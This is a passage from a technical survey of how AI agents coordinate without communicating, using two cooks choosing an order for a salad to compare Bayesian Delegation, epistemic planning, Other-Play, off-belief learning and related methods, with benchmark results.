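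Suppose two allocations start out equally likely and differ only in whether cook B is plating the tomato or the lettuce. B makes a move that is worth one unit more (about the penalty for one time step) if B is plating the tomato than if B is plating the lettuce, and the sums in the denominator are the same in both cases. The odds for the tomato become $e^{1.3}$, or about 3.7 to 1. After a second such move they are $e^{2.6}$, or about 13.5 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. If the prior had favoured the lettuce by 2 to 1, the odds for the tomato after the same two moves would be only 6.7 to 1.

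The cook acts on whichever allocation is now most probable. If its partner has a different sub-task, it predicts the partner's movements and plans around them. When a sub-task is completed or a new one becomes available, the cook resets its probabilities to a fresh prior.

Unusually, each cook judges its own behaviour as an outsider would, ignoring what it privately intended a moment ago. The cooks' beliefs stay close because they all work from the same evidence. Their beliefs can still differ a little because each cook runs the planning program separately and the program explores at random.

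In one salad run, both cooks were at first unsure who should chop the lettuce, then settled on the same answer. Later they both dropped plans to plate the lettuce first and plated the tomato instead. The cooks used other orders in other runs, so they weren't following a fixed preference for one order.

### How well it worked

Wang and colleagues tested the program on three recipes in three kitchens, with 20 random seeds for each combination. They compared it with four simpler programs. The "fixed beliefs" program has the same prior but never updates it, while the "uniform priors" program updates but starts with all allocations equally likely. The "divide and conquer" program never lets two cooks share a sub-task, and the "greedy" program ignores its partners. In these tests, every cook on a team ran the same program.

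| Program | Time steps, two cooks | Time steps, three cooks | Sub-tasks completed, two cooks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian Delegation | 35.3 | 34.5 | 98% |
| Fixed beliefs | 37.6 | 41.3 | 95% |
| Uniform priors | 50.4 | 56.8 | 94% |
| Divide and conquer | 71.6 | 67.2 | 61% |
| Greedy | 71.1 | 75.9 | 57% |

Bayesian Delegation was fastest, but most of its lead came from its prior, a good starting guess that both cooks could work out for themselves, much like a rule fixed in advance. Two cooks took 15 more steps without the prior, but only 2.3 more without the updates from watching each other. That second difference is about the size of its standard error, so chance could easily have produced it. With three cooks, updating saved nearly seven steps, which is harder to attribute to chance.

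The average also covers many runs in which order hardly mattered. Order matters most for the salad in the fully divided kitchen, where cooks that don't learn from each other can match their routes only by luck. That is one of nine combinations of dish and kitchen, so a delay of 20 steps there and nowhere else would raise the overall average by just 2.2. The average gain could therefore be small even if the effect on agreeing on an order were large.

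Wang and colleagues also tried mixed pairs, in which the cooks ran different programs. A greedy cook took 71.1 steps with another greedy cook and 58.9 with a Bayesian Delegation partner, but a uniform-priors partner helped almost as much, at 60.7 steps. Across all the mixed pairs, Bayesian Delegation averaged 48.3 steps and uniform priors 48.8, which is no real difference. The partners also weren't very different from one another, since all five programs had the same list of sub-tasks.

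Pairs of cooks seem to do better when one of them leads. Two uniform-priors cooks, who watch each other and start with no idea what to do, needed about 50 steps. When a uniform-priors cook worked with a fixed-beliefs cook, who has a good plan and never changes it, the pair needed 38.

Wang and colleagues also compared the program's guesses with people's. They showed 45 people six scenes of two cooks at work and asked them, as each scene unfolded, how likely it was that each cook was doing each sub-task. Bayesian Delegation matched their answers better than the other four programs did. In the ambiguous scene where a cook carries a tomato to the counter, the people's and the program's estimates both came to favour plating after a few more steps. This is decent evidence that the program infers sub-tasks from actions roughly as people do, although Wang and colleagues had chosen $\beta$ to fit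 data from the same experiment. The experiment doesn't show how well the people would have coordinated as cooks, because they only watched.

### Inferring what "we" are doing

Some actions make little sense unless two cooks are working together. Suppose a cook in the fully divided kitchen has the tomatoes but no knife, and puts a whole tomato on the dividing counter. This achieves nothing if the cook is working alone, but it is the best move available if the two cooks are chopping the tomato together. Bayesian Delegation includes shared sub-tasks in its list, so it can treat this action as evidence of a *joint intention*, an intention to do something together. The divide-and-conquer program has no shared sub-tasks in its list, and it failed in this kitchen.

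To carry out a shared sub-task, each cook works out the best pair of moves as if a single planner controlled them both, then makes its own move from that pair. Wang and colleagues took this step from a 2016 model of joint intentions by Max Kleiman-Weiner and others. It resembles team reasoning, except that the cooks also observe each other's movements, which can favour one of several equally good ways to make the salad.

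However, the cooks don't know when their own half of a sub-task is finished. If one cook has to pass both the lettuce and the tomato across the counter for the other to chop, it should move on to the tomato as soon as it has put the lettuce down, but it considers itself busy with the lettuce until the other cook has chopped it. For the same reason, a cook can't prepare for a sub-task whose preconditions aren't met yet.

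### Eager and lazy agents

Bayesian Delegation usually works, but it isn't guaranteed to. Researchers in *epistemic planning*, which takes account of what each agent knows, have looked for conditions that guarantee success. They study *implicit coordination*, in which each agent makes a plan for the whole team without negotiating it with the others. *Cooperative Epistemic Multi-Agent Planning for Implicit Coordination* introduced a way to build such plans by having the planner take each agent's perspective in turn. At each step of the plan, the agent due to act must be able to tell from what it knows at that point that its action leads to the goal.

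In *Better Eager Than Lazy*, Bolander, Engesser and colleagues (2018) prove that agents can deadlock on tasks they are able to solve if they are *lazy*, meaning that they prefer plans in which somebody else acts. Suppose either of two cooks could deliver the salad with one action. "You deliver it" is a good plan for each cook, but if both adopt it, neither delivers the salad.

*Eager* agents prefer plans in which they act themselves. They don't deadlock, but they can repeat the same moves without reaching their goal. For example, suppose a chess piece starts in the middle of a row of five squares. One agent can only move it left and the other can only move it right, and they succeed if it reaches either end. The first agent moves it left, the second moves it back, and this can go on forever.

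Eager agents avoid this problem if they consider only the shortest plans. After the first agent moves the piece left, the piece is one square from the left end and three from the right, so the second agent's shortest plan is to let the first one finish. Bolander and colleagues prove that such agents always succeed if they all observe the same things and plan for every situation that could arise.

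Uncertainty makes "shortest" harder to define. Suppose the piece is in the middle, but the agent who moves it left thinks it might be one square further right, and the agent who moves it right thinks it might be one square further left. In the worst case, each agent counts three moves to its own end and two to the other's, so each waits for the other. Bolander and colleagues avoid this by counting each plan's moves from the viewpoint of the agent who has to make them. Both plans then need three moves, and eagerness breaks the tie.

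Even this can fail if the agents know different things about the goal. If one agent knows only that the left end counts as success and the other knows only that the right end does, they pull the piece back and forth regardless of how they plan. Bolander and colleagues conclude that no type of agent can succeed at every solvable task of this kind. However, the agents they study don't draw conclusions from each other's past moves. An agent that did might realise that its partner must have a reason for pulling left.

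The salad meets the conditions for the positive result, as long as the cooks act one at a time. At first all three routes are equally short. If the first cook to act puts the tomato on a plate, the shortest plan for both cooks is then to add the lettuce to that plate. But in Wang and colleagues' kitchens everyone moves at once, so two eager cooks could put the tomato and the lettuce on separate plates in the same time step. The proof doesn't cover this case.

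Finding the shortest plan can also take a lot of computing. *Implicitly Coordinated Multi-Agent Path Finding under Destination Uncertainty* (Nebel, Bolander and colleagues, 2019) studies robots that have to get past each other in tight spaces and can coordinate only by observing each other's movements. Eager robots with shortest plans always arrive, but finding those plans is NP-complete. Robots can avoid this computation by treating every move so far as part of their plan and never returning to an earlier arrangement. They still always arrive, but in the worst case the journey is exponentially longer. If the robots don't know each other's destinations, deciding whether a plan of limited length exists is PSPACE-complete, which computer scientists believe is harder still. Nebel and colleagues take this as evidence of how valuable it is to talk before starting. The difficulty comes mainly from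 the number of robots. If that number is small and fixed, the computing time grows only as a power of the size of the space.

### Actions that are easy to read

Besides interpreting each other, the cooks can act in ways that are easy to interpret, which roboticists call *legible* action. Sometimes this takes no extra moves. Suppose the tomato is three squares ahead of a cook and two to the right, and the lettuce is three ahead and two to the left. Reaching the tomato takes five moves in any order. If the cook goes straight ahead first, the first three moves don't show the partner which ingredient the cook is heading for. If the cook steps right first, the odds shift to about 17 to 1 in favour of the tomato after one move, using Bayesian Delegation's formula and its cost of 1.1 for each move. Bayesian Delegation doesn't favour stepping right first, because it chooses the best action for the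 sub-task and both first moves are equally good.

In *Implicit Coordination using Active Epistemic Inference for Multi-Robot Systems* (Bramblett, Reasoner and Bezzo, 2025), each robot chooses its movements by considering both where they lead and how they will look to the others. In one example, three robots have two jobs to do, and one of the jobs needs two robots. There are three ways to divide the robots between the jobs, and each robot keeps a probability for each way. It prefers movements that should leave less uncertainty about who is going where. Robots that reasoned only from their own observations could settle on a wrong belief about each other, while robots that also considered the others' viewpoints made their intentions clear. In simulations, considering the others' viewpoints did better than both greedy assignment and reasoning from a robot's own observations alone. These robots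 had to agree on who goes where, not on an order, but a cook could use the same method to make its route obvious.

Agents can learn even from each other's detours and pauses. In *Some Thoughts on Forward Induction in Multi-Agent-Path Finding Under Destination Uncertainty*, Nebel describes a robot with two possible destinations that could go straight to one of them but moves away from it. If robots always take the shortest plan, the others can rule that destination out, which makes some otherwise unsolvable problems solvable. Similarly, a cook who walks past the chopped lettuce with an empty plate is probably not about to plate the lettuce. But Nebel points out that this only works if the others recognise the signal, so all the agents have to reason at the same level. A partner that doesn't expect signals may mistake a deliberate pause for hesitation and start on a route of its own.

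An agent can also act so that its partner's next action reveals the partner's goal. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), a robot helps a person cook one of 30 dishes without being told which. Many of the dishes begin with the same steps. The robot does steps that suit many dishes, such as fetching a spoon, and leaves the person the steps that reveal the dish. For example, if the dish could be a salad or a stew, the robot collects the remaining shared ingredients, then sees whether the person puts the kale in the bowl or the pan.

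In simulation, a dish took an average of 18.7 steps without wasted steps. This robot and its simulated partner needed 0.7 extra steps, compared with 11.0 for a version of Bayesian Delegation. The comparison is a little unfair to Bayesian Delegation, which Ghose and colleagues had to adapt because their cooks took turns and couldn't share a sub-task. The real-robot tests were two demonstrations in which a researcher played the human partner.

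The robot also wasn't trying to find out the person's order. Ghose and colleagues deliberately ignore differences between two ways of making the same dish unless they help to tell dishes apart. A designer could adapt the method to the salad by treating each route as a separate goal. Once both foods are chopped, the three routes call for different next steps, so a cook using this method should let the partner go first at that point. If both cooks are programmed to do that, they are lazy agents, and neither plates the food because each is waiting for the other.

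### Acting on a correct guess

Correctly guessing a partner's plan helps an agent only if it then changes what it does. Goel, Ellendula and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents guess correctly but carry on as before in *Bayesian Partner Modelling enables Adaptive Replanning for LLM Coordination*. The agents use a language model to choose between tasks such as chopping and plating. The researchers' program keeps a Bayesian estimate of the partner's current task. It interrupts its own task only when that estimate has been stable and confident and the partner then does something unlikely under it.

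They compared the new program with ProAgent, an earlier agent that lacks this mechanism. In an open kitchen, the new program identified the partner's task correctly 79% of the time and ProAgent 78%. But even when ProAgent identified the task correctly, its own action didn't fit with it 41% of the time, compared with 20% for the new program. So much of the failure to coordinate did not come from misreading the partner.

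Agents can also go wrong by changing plans too readily. With one group of partners, the new program changed plans about twice per episode and scored 1,533 points. A version that reconsidered every ten steps did so 43 times and scored 1,490. The extra reconsidering brought no benefit and used more computing time.

Letting agents observe more doesn't seem to be enough either. In *Benchmarking the Limits of In-Context Reinforcement Learning for Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026 benchmark), trained agents that were given their team-mates' exact actions adapted little better than agents that weren't. These agents had to learn how intentions lead to actions, whereas Bayesian Delegation has an explicit theory of this.

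In most real kitchens, the partner is sometimes out of sight. Yang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner*, trained an agent to keep track of a partner it can't see. The agent estimates where the partner could have gone since it was last visible and what it will probably do next. With 12 unfamiliar partners, the agent scored 249 in an open layout, compared with 166 for the best rival method. The scores don't show how much of this difference came from tracking the partner, because the agent had also trained with a more varied set of partners. If the agents can talk, they can share some of the information they can't observe. *Dynamic Task Allocation with Dialogue* (2026) treats what a partner says as further evidence in a Bayesian update, and finds that communication matters more when agents have less information.

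Both of these newer methods for cooking games did worst where the agents depended on each other most. In a layout called Forced Coordination, Goel and colleagues' program never averaged more than 45 points with any group of partners, and Yang and colleagues' agent scored 25, compared with 24 for the best rival. Goel and colleagues attribute much of their program's poor performance to the language model's planning, so the low scores don't prove that the agents misread each other. Still, the evidence that watching helps is weakest where a mismatched order does the most harm.

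### Where watching falls short

Agents often can't infer a partner's chosen order from early actions, because the same action can fit several orders. Chopping does in the salad example, and even fetching a plate fits more than one route. Knowing the partner's abilities may not be enough either. *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork* (2026) presents a method for inferring what a partner can and can't do, such as that a cook can't chop, but notes that many joint plans in *Overcooked* score about the same, so agents also need to share conventions.

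When the evidence is balanced, two cooks may both yield. Wang and colleagues' program can break a deadlock by yielding to its partner, but only if the partner doesn't yield too. If each cook independently yields with probability $y$ whenever they conflict, exactly one of them yields with probability $2y(1-y)$. If both yield half the time, they resolve half their conflicts at the first attempt. If both yield 90% of the time, they resolve only 18% at the first attempt and need about 5.6 attempts on average. They would do better if one cook usually yielded and the other rarely did, but they would have to agree on who takes which role.

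The inference requires more computation as teams grow. With $m$ open sub-tasks and $n$ cooks, there are $m^n$ allocations to consider. Three open sub-tasks give 9 allocations for two cooks, 27 for three and 243 for five. Wang and colleagues' simulations, mostly of small kitchens with simple recipes, took roughly three hours each on one processor core with just two cooks. To reduce the computation, Bramblett and colleagues' robots first narrow the jobs to a smaller set, and Ghose and colleagues' robot looks four actions ahead but considers only the five most likely at each point, which leaves 625 sequences. Wang and colleagues expect that bigger groups will also need hierarchies, norms and conventions.

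All of these methods also need a list, made in advance, of what the partner might be doing. Bayesian Delegation gets its sub-tasks from the recipe, and Goel and colleagues wrote their list of tasks by hand. Bayes' rule then divides all the probability among the tasks on the list, even if the right one is missing. Suppose a cook decides to make a dressing that isn't in the recipe, and the oil is next to the lettuce. After the cook takes two steps toward the oil, the agent watching may be 93% sure that the cook is going to plate the lettuce.

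## Can separately trained agents learn to choose the same order?

The designers of Bayesian Delegation had to write down a theory of how cooks choose their actions, but *reinforcement learning* doesn't need one. A program tries actions in a simulated kitchen, receives a reward when it delivers the dish, and becomes more likely to repeat what it did. It needs a partner to practise with, usually a copy of itself. This self-play produces pairs that work together very well, but the order they settle on depends on chance during training.

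Suppose the kitchen treats tomato and lettuce alike. Plating either one first pays 10 if both cooks do the same and 0 if they don't. If we ignore the combine-first route for now, and both copies plate the tomato first with probability $p$, their expected payoff is

$$10\left(p^2 + (1-p)^2\right).$$

This is lowest, at 5, when $p = 1/2$, and rises as $p$ moves away from $1/2$ in either direction. A pair that starts at 51% does slightly better by choosing the tomato first more often, so training pushes it further that way until it always plates the tomato first. Likewise, a pair that starts at 49% ends up always plating the lettuce first. The program's initial settings are random, so the order the pair ends up with is also random.

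*A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Treutlein, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of robots that avoid each other by swerving left or right. Each training run settles on one side at random, so robots from separate runs crash half the time.

Cross-play exposes the problem by pairing agents from different runs. Let $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2)$ be the average total reward when an agent from run A takes the first role and an agent from run B takes the second. The self-play score of run A is $J(\pi_A^1, \pi_A^2)$. The cross-play score of runs A and B is

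$$\tfrac{1}{2}\left[J(\pi_A^1, \pi_B^2) + J(\pi_B^1, \pi_A^2)\right],$$

which tries both ways of sharing out the roles. In the salad example every run scores 10 in self-play, but two runs chosen at random average only 5 in cross-play.

The drop can be much bigger in a complicated game. In Hanabi, a cooperative card game, players see each other's cards but not their own, and can give only a limited number of hints. The maximum score is 25. Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2020), in *"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination*, trained 12 agents with a leading self-play method. The agents averaged 24.0 points with their own training partners and 2.5 with each other.

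### Unfamiliar situations

A low cross-play score doesn't prove that agents have incompatible conventions, because an agent may also fail in situations it never saw in training. For example, a cook that has always plated the tomato first has never seen lettuce alone on a plate. When it sees this, it may do nothing useful, even though adding the tomato would finish the salad.

*OvercookedV2* (Gessler, Ellis and colleagues, 2025) tested how much of the drop comes from such unfamiliar situations. The researchers let mismatched agents play the original Overcooked benchmark, then started further training from situations saved from those games. Each agent still practised only with its own copy. In the Forced Coordination layout, the average cross-play score rose from 138 to 193, close to the self-play score of 200. In a larger layout, it rose from 59 to 140. The researchers conclude that the original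 benchmark mostly tests whether agents can handle unfamiliar situations.

This *state-augmented* training should also help with some ordering mismatches. A cook that has practised on half-finished salads of every kind can continue whichever route its partner has started. The training doesn't help if both cooks plate different foods at the same moment. The method also gave all ten runs a shared set of situations from their own mismatched games, which agents from different makers wouldn't have.

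### Other-Play

Hu and colleagues' remedy for arbitrary conventions is *Other-Play*, which uses the symmetries of a task. A *symmetry* is a way of relabelling the task's states, actions and observations that leaves its rules and rewards unchanged. In this kitchen, swapping "tomato" and "lettuce" is one. Other-Play looks for the policy that does best when a random symmetry relabels one partner's half of it:

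$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{\phi \sim \Phi}\left[J\left(\pi^1, \phi(\pi^2)\right)\right].$$

Here $\Phi$ is the set of symmetries, including the one that changes nothing, and $\phi$ is drawn uniformly from it. Each copy gets its own random labelling at the start of every practice game. One copy may see a tomato where the other sees a lettuce, so "tomato first" can't become a convention.

Suppose the cooks can again take the third route, combining the foods first, and that it gives a reward of $c$ if both take it. Mismatched routes still give no reward.

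| Route both copies learn | Names unchanged | Names swapped for one copy | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tomato first | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Lettuce first | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Combine first | $c$ | $c$ | $c$ |

Mixing the routes doesn't help. If both copies combine first with probability $r$ and otherwise plate a food first, their average is $5(1-r)^2 + cr^2$, which is highest when $r$ is 0 or 1. Other-Play therefore selects combining first whenever $c$ is more than 5.

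If $c$ is 8, self-play agents score 10 with their training partners and 5 with partners from other runs, while Other-Play agents score 8 with both. An agent that maximised its self-play score would never choose the combine-first route, because it can always score 10 with its copy. In the original salad task, all three routes are equally good, so choosing the safer one does not lower the score. If $c$ is only 4, Other-Play agents score higher by plating a food first, even though they match only half the time.

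Human players can notice the same asymmetry between the routes, but Other-Play agents find it without any names or background knowledge.

In Hanabi, swapping the colours of the cards leaves the game unchanged. Adding Other-Play with this symmetry raised the average cross-play score from 2.5 to 15.3, and to 22.1 when the agents also learned to predict which of their cards they could play. Hu and colleagues then asked 20 members of a board game club to play with an Other-Play agent and a self-play agent. The members averaged 15.8 points with the Other-Play agent and 9.2 with the self-play agent. This is encouraging, though each person played only one game with each agent.

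The designer has to know the symmetries beforehand, and they depend on the layout. Swapping tomato and lettuce is a symmetry only if the two foods are in equivalent places, or if the relabelling also swaps the two sides of the kitchen. If the tomato is one step closer to the plates, the swap is not an exact symmetry. Plating the tomato first is then slightly better, and Other-Play allows agents to choose it. Separate training runs would still have to detect that small advantage reliably.

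### What symmetry can't settle

Even if both cooks plan to combine the foods, they have to chop them first. Chopping the tomato first and chopping the lettuce first are symmetric options, so Other-Play gives the cooks no way to prefer one. If each cook picks a food at random, they reach for the same one half the time. This usually does little harm, provided they can settle who switches to the other food.

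Treutlein and colleagues found that Other-Play can settle such questions arbitrarily. In one of their games, two agents try to pull the same lever, and one agent also has an extra job at the end, which makes the agents distinguishable. After a mismatch, the policies that score best under Other-Play always make one particular agent switch levers, but two separately trained agents could disagree about which one. Treutlein and colleagues would prefer both agents to choose at random again, but that scores lower under Other-Play.

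Two policies can also tie when no relabelling turns one into the other. In another of their games, two agents choose between two levers twice, earning 1 point for each match and losing 1 for each mismatch. Other-Play agents have to choose at random in the first round. If they match, repeating the choice and switching levers are equally good rules for the second round, as in Goyal and Janssen's objection to learning from precedent.

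Two agents that both repeat or both switch average 0.5 points over the two rounds. If one repeats and the other switches, they always mismatch after an initial success and average −0.5. When half the training runs learn each rule, random pairs average zero, which is no better than choosing at random throughout.

The same difficulty arises when two cooks have to make a soup and a salad together and either order takes equally long. Soup and salad have different steps, so no relabelling swaps them. Both orders get the highest possible score under Other-Play, so separate training runs can choose different ones.

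Treutlein and colleagues fix this with a *tie-breaking function*, which gives every policy a number. Each designer trains up to 32 policies and keeps the one with the highest number. The function must ignore labels and be the same for all designers. In the experiments, the designers shared a neural network with random settings as their tie-breaking function, which brought cross-play scores close to the best possible.

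They also prove that Other-Play with suitable tie-breaking is optimal when designers can share a learning method but not labels. But they find this solution unsatisfying, and I think they're right, because the shared random network used to break ties is just an arbitrary rule fixed in advance. A preference for simpler policies would be less arbitrary and favour repeating a successful choice.

### Reading past actions literally

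Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Off-Belief Learning*, avoid the need for a list of symmetries by controlling what agents infer from each other's actions. The agent treats everyone's past actions as if they had come from a fixed starting policy $\pi_0$, but expects everyone's future actions to come from the new policy $\pi_1$ that it is learning. It chooses action $a$ with probability

$$\pi_1(a \mid \tau) \propto \exp\left(Q^{\pi_0 \to \pi_1}(a \mid \tau)/T\right),$$

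where $\tau$ is what the agent has seen and done so far, $Q$ is the reward it expects under those two assumptions, and $T$ sets how random its choices are.

Hu and colleagues prove that for a given $\pi_0$ and $T$ only one such policy exists, so separate runs should all reach it. Only one agent makes the last move of the task, and its beliefs about the past come from $\pi_0$, so the formula gives a single answer for that move. That answer determines what the agent moving before it should expect, and so on back to the start. Equally good actions get equal probabilities, so training doesn't have to break ties.

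This would solve the salad problem if the two cooks took turns. The first cook to act after the chopping would choose one of the three equally good routes at random, and the other would see which one and follow it. But the proof assumes that only one agent acts at a time. When both cooks move at once, even the last move can be a coordination game with several solutions, so the argument that works backward from the end of the task no longer holds.

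If $\pi_0$ is completely random, the agents learn nothing about hidden facts from a partner's choices. Suppose only one of two cooks can see the recipe, and that cook goes to fetch lettuce. The other doesn't conclude that the recipe needs lettuce, because a random partner would fetch it just as often for a recipe without lettuce. Designers can recover such inferences by using the finished policy as the starting policy for another round of training, or *level*. In Hanabi, the first level scores 20.9 in self-play, and the fourth averages 23.8 in cross-play. Each level takes more computation, and Chirra and colleagues point out that the method needs a simulator that can replay imagined versions of the past.

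### Rewarding randomness

A simpler method is ordinary self-play with a larger bonus for *entropy*. Entropy measures how evenly an agent spreads its choices, and training programs often add a small bonus for it to keep the agent from settling too early. *High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs* (Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2025) proves that with a large enough bonus, training leads to the same policy from any starting point, and that this policy treats symmetric options alike. After training, the agent always takes its most probable action.

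The proof covers idealised training that follows the exact direction of improvement in infinitely small steps. Forkel and colleagues originally extended it to the noisy steps of real training, but they found a mistake in the extension and now present it as a conjecture.

With a bonus of 0.01, two-player Hanabi agents scored 24.5 in self-play and 15.5 in cross-play. With a bonus of 0.05, they scored 24.5 in both, and the designers didn't have to list any symmetries.

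Whether the method helps agents choose the same order depends on how much they lose when their choices don't match. Forkel and colleagues illustrate this with a game much like the salad example. In kitchen terms, plating the same food first scores 2 points, plating different foods first loses 2, and combining scores 1 whatever the partner does. Against a partner who chooses at random, plating a food first scores 1/3 on average, less than combining, so agents trained with a lot of randomness learn to combine.

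In the salad table above, however, combining is rewarded only if the partner combines too. Against a random partner, combining is worth $c/3$ on average, while plating the tomato first is worth 10/3. If $c$ is 8, a large entropy bonus makes agents lean slightly towards the two plating routes, equally for each. When the agents then stop choosing randomly, tiny differences between training runs decide which food they plate first. High-entropy training therefore fails when $c$ is between 5 and 10, where Other-Play succeeds. If $c$ is 10, all three routes are tied.

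Forkel and colleagues found similar failures when a good plan needs a reliable partner. In one game, an agent can give up points to show its partner a hidden animal, which the partner then has to name. High-entropy agents learned to show the animal when the penalty was 3 points. When it was 8, they abandoned this plan because their unpredictable partners too often wasted the information, even though the plan was still the best one that treated symmetric options alike.

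### Practising with varied partners

Another approach is to train an agent with many different partners. In *Fictitious Co-Play*, designers first train a collection of agents by self-play and save copies at different stages of training, so that some are skilled and others aren't. They then train a new agent to do as well as possible on average with these partners. An agent that has trained with both tomato-first and lettuce-first cooks can learn to watch which food is plated first and follow that order.

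Training an agent with a collection of self-play partners works only if they resemble the partners it will later meet. Self-play may rarely produce some conventions, so the collection can contain very few examples of them. The agent also learns to follow, because every partner it practised with had a fixed way of working. Two agents trained this way may each wait for the other to begin.

*ConventionPlay* (Sriraman, Vasilaki and Loftin, 2026) trains agents that can also lead. It groups self-play agents by convention, checking which ones score well together, then trains partners that can each adapt to some but not all of the conventions. The final agent practises with both the fixed self-play agents and the adaptable partners. It learns to try a better convention for a few steps, then give way if the partner doesn't follow.

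One of the tests, Task-Relay, is unusually close to the problem of choosing an order. Two agents use tools to build an object that only one agent can hold at a time. They can build it with any of five tool sequences, but both have to follow the same one. Scores are percentages of the task's range. ConventionPlay has two versions, which sort the conventions differently, and the table shows the one that scored higher.

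| Partners | Value of the five sequences | ConventionPlay | Best rival method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptable | All equal | 83 | 83 |
| Adaptable | All different | 54 | 14 |
| Fixed | All equal | 83 | 90 |
| Fixed | All different | 45 | 44 |

Many of the rival agents deadlocked with adaptable partners because each side kept making harmless moves while waiting for the other to commit. ConventionPlay did far better when some sequences were worth more than others. When all five sequences were worth the same, as the salad's routes are, it only matched Fictitious Co-Play, and did worse with fixed partners.

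Trying out an order is also safer in Task-Relay than in the salad kitchen, because the agents can abandon a sequence and return the object to its starting state. A cook can't undo plating, so it would have to signal its preferred order beforehand. The researchers also specified how many conventions the program should look for, which a designer may not know for a new task.

### Overcooked V2

Gessler and colleagues created Overcooked V2 because preparing agents better for unfamiliar situations had solved much of the original benchmark. The cooks make soups from three ingredients, and in the new layouts only one cook can see which soup to make. In the demonstration layouts, the other cook must infer the recipe from what its partner puts in the pot. In the button layouts, the informed cook can reveal the recipe for a small penalty. In the feedback layouts, the cooks learn only whether each delivery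 was correct, and must develop a signalling system as they go.

The table shows average scores on the simpler layout of each type, with self-play first and cross-play second. Scores can be negative because agents lose points for wrong deliveries.

| Training method | Demonstration | Button | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary self-play | 172 / 36 | 154 / −55 | 145 / −81 |
| State-augmented | 170 / 112 | 156 / −17 | 161 / −55 |
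| Other-Play | 149 / 47 | 122 / 4 | 121 / −3 |
| Fictitious Co-Play | 22 / 1 | 64 / 46 | 35 / 6 |

Self-play agents had invented private signals, such as putting an ingredient on the middle counter, which meant nothing to partners from other training runs. Other-Play swapped the names of the two recipe ingredients, which reduced the losses but left cross-play scores low. Fictitious Co-Play scored poorly on the simple demonstration layout even in self-play, perhaps because Gessler and colleagues used a small collection of partners. State-augmented training did best on that layout, but on the larger demonstration layout it scored 60 in cross-play, compared with 62 for Other-Play. Chirra and colleagues' coding agents have since scored at least 174 in cross-play on the simple layout.

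The benchmark tests only part of the ordering problem. The cooks can add the three ingredients to the pot in any order and get the same soup. It does matter which cook goes first, because the uninformed cook should let its partner add the ingredient that reveals the recipe before committing to one. Most of the difficulty is in knowing what an action means, so a low score on these layouts isn't good evidence that agents would choose incompatible routes for the salad.

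The Other-Play result also depends heavily on how the agents see the kitchen. *Grounded Joint-Attention Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Benintendi, Ruhdorfer and colleagues, 2026) trained Other-Play agents on the simple demonstration layout with a view centred on the agent instead of a fixed map. These agents scored 117 in cross-play, up from 47 in the original result. With the fixed map, agents had developed conventions about particular places in the kitchen, which swapping the ingredients' names doesn't prevent. However, ordinary self-play agents scored 104 with the new view, so most of the improvement probably came from the view and other changes to the set-up rather than from Other-Play.

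### Sharing attention

When symmetric options remain, agents need something that happens during the task to tell the options apart. People often look at an object before they reach for it, and a partner can follow their gaze. Benintendi and colleagues built a similar signal into Other-Play. Each agent's neural network calculates how much attention to give each part of the scene, and the agent receives a map of its partner's attention from one step earlier. Training rewards an agent for attending to the objects its partner will attend to next.

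The test was a game in which two agents have to choose the same card from a set of five. The agents see the cards in different positions and colours, so no rule such as "take the red one" can work. They have seven steps to prepare before each makes a private choice. Ordinary Other-Play agents matched about one time in five, as chance would predict. Agents that shared their attention matched 87% of the time with their training partners and 82% with partners from other runs. Removing the attention map, the reward for attending to the same objects, or the random relabelling reduced matching with partners from other runs to about chance.

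The comparison with ordinary Other-Play shows that a signal helps, but it is uneven because ordinary Other-Play agents had no information about each other in this game. The 82% result is also below what is possible. In the earlier example with five identical crates, agents that could see each other's choices and followed the best rule were certain to match by the third round. Seven steps of visible attention should be enough for agents to do the same here.

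On the simple demonstration layout of Overcooked V2, sharing attention raised the cross-play score from 117 to 132, even though the cooks' fields of view overlapped only about two-thirds of the time. In the salad kitchen, sharing attention could help the cooks settle which food each of them chops, or which food goes on the plate first, before anyone touches anything.

It is debatable whether this counts as acting without communication. The agents pass an internal map directly to each other, which is close to sending a message, whereas a person's gaze is visible to anyone nearby. A partner built by another developer would have to produce the same kind of map. The method also needs a program that picks out the relevant objects during training.

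### Finding conventions inside a policy

A drop in score from self-play to cross-play suggests that agents had a private convention but doesn't show what it was. *What and Where in Identifying and Quantifying Conventions* (Fukushima and Puphal, 2026) locates conventions in Hanabi by measuring how much players seem to know beyond what the rules let them know. Each time someone plays a card, a program calculates the chance that the play will fail, using only the literal content of the hints and the cards in view. The *convention gap* is the average predicted failure rate minus the actual one. If the program predicts that 30% of plays will fail and 8% do, the gap is 22 percentage points.

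For off-belief learning agents, the gap rose from 1.6 points at the first level, where agents read hints literally, to 21.7 at the fifth. Human players from an online community had a larger gap, 26.2 points, but a lower average score (18.5, against 24.2 for the fifth-level agents), so the gap doesn't just reflect skill. The humans' gap was larger mainly because they used hints about one card to tell a partner to play a different one, which the agents hardly ever did. This community teaches its members a published set of conventions, so other people may play differently.

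A similar measure could reveal conventions about order. An experimenter could record how often a second cook prepares for the same route as the first before anything in the kitchen shows which route the first is taking. With three equally likely routes, cooks without a convention should match about a third of the time. A much higher rate would suggest a shared convention, and when the rate rises would show which step the convention depends on.

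Fukushima and Puphal also blocked the agents from making plays in situations where the gap was large. Blocking one situation lowered scores little more than blocking equally frequent plays at random, partly because the agents made similar plays in other situations instead. Blocking several at once lowered scores by 1.84 points, although the separate reductions added up to only 0.77. Designers who try to remove arbitrary conventions during training face a similar problem. When Other-Play hid the names of the ingredients in Overcooked V2, agents used positions in the kitchen instead. Some of Hu and colleagues' Hanabi agents couldn't rely on particular colours, so they used a hint of any colour to mean "play your fifth card".

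## Do language-model agents choose compatible orders?

Language models learn from text that includes many recipes, so two cooks run by different models might share an idea of how people usually make a salad without having been trained together. In 2026, Hayler and colleagues found that leading models often failed at very simple coordination problems, but Chirra and colleagues found that newer models coordinated well with unfamiliar partners in much harder games.

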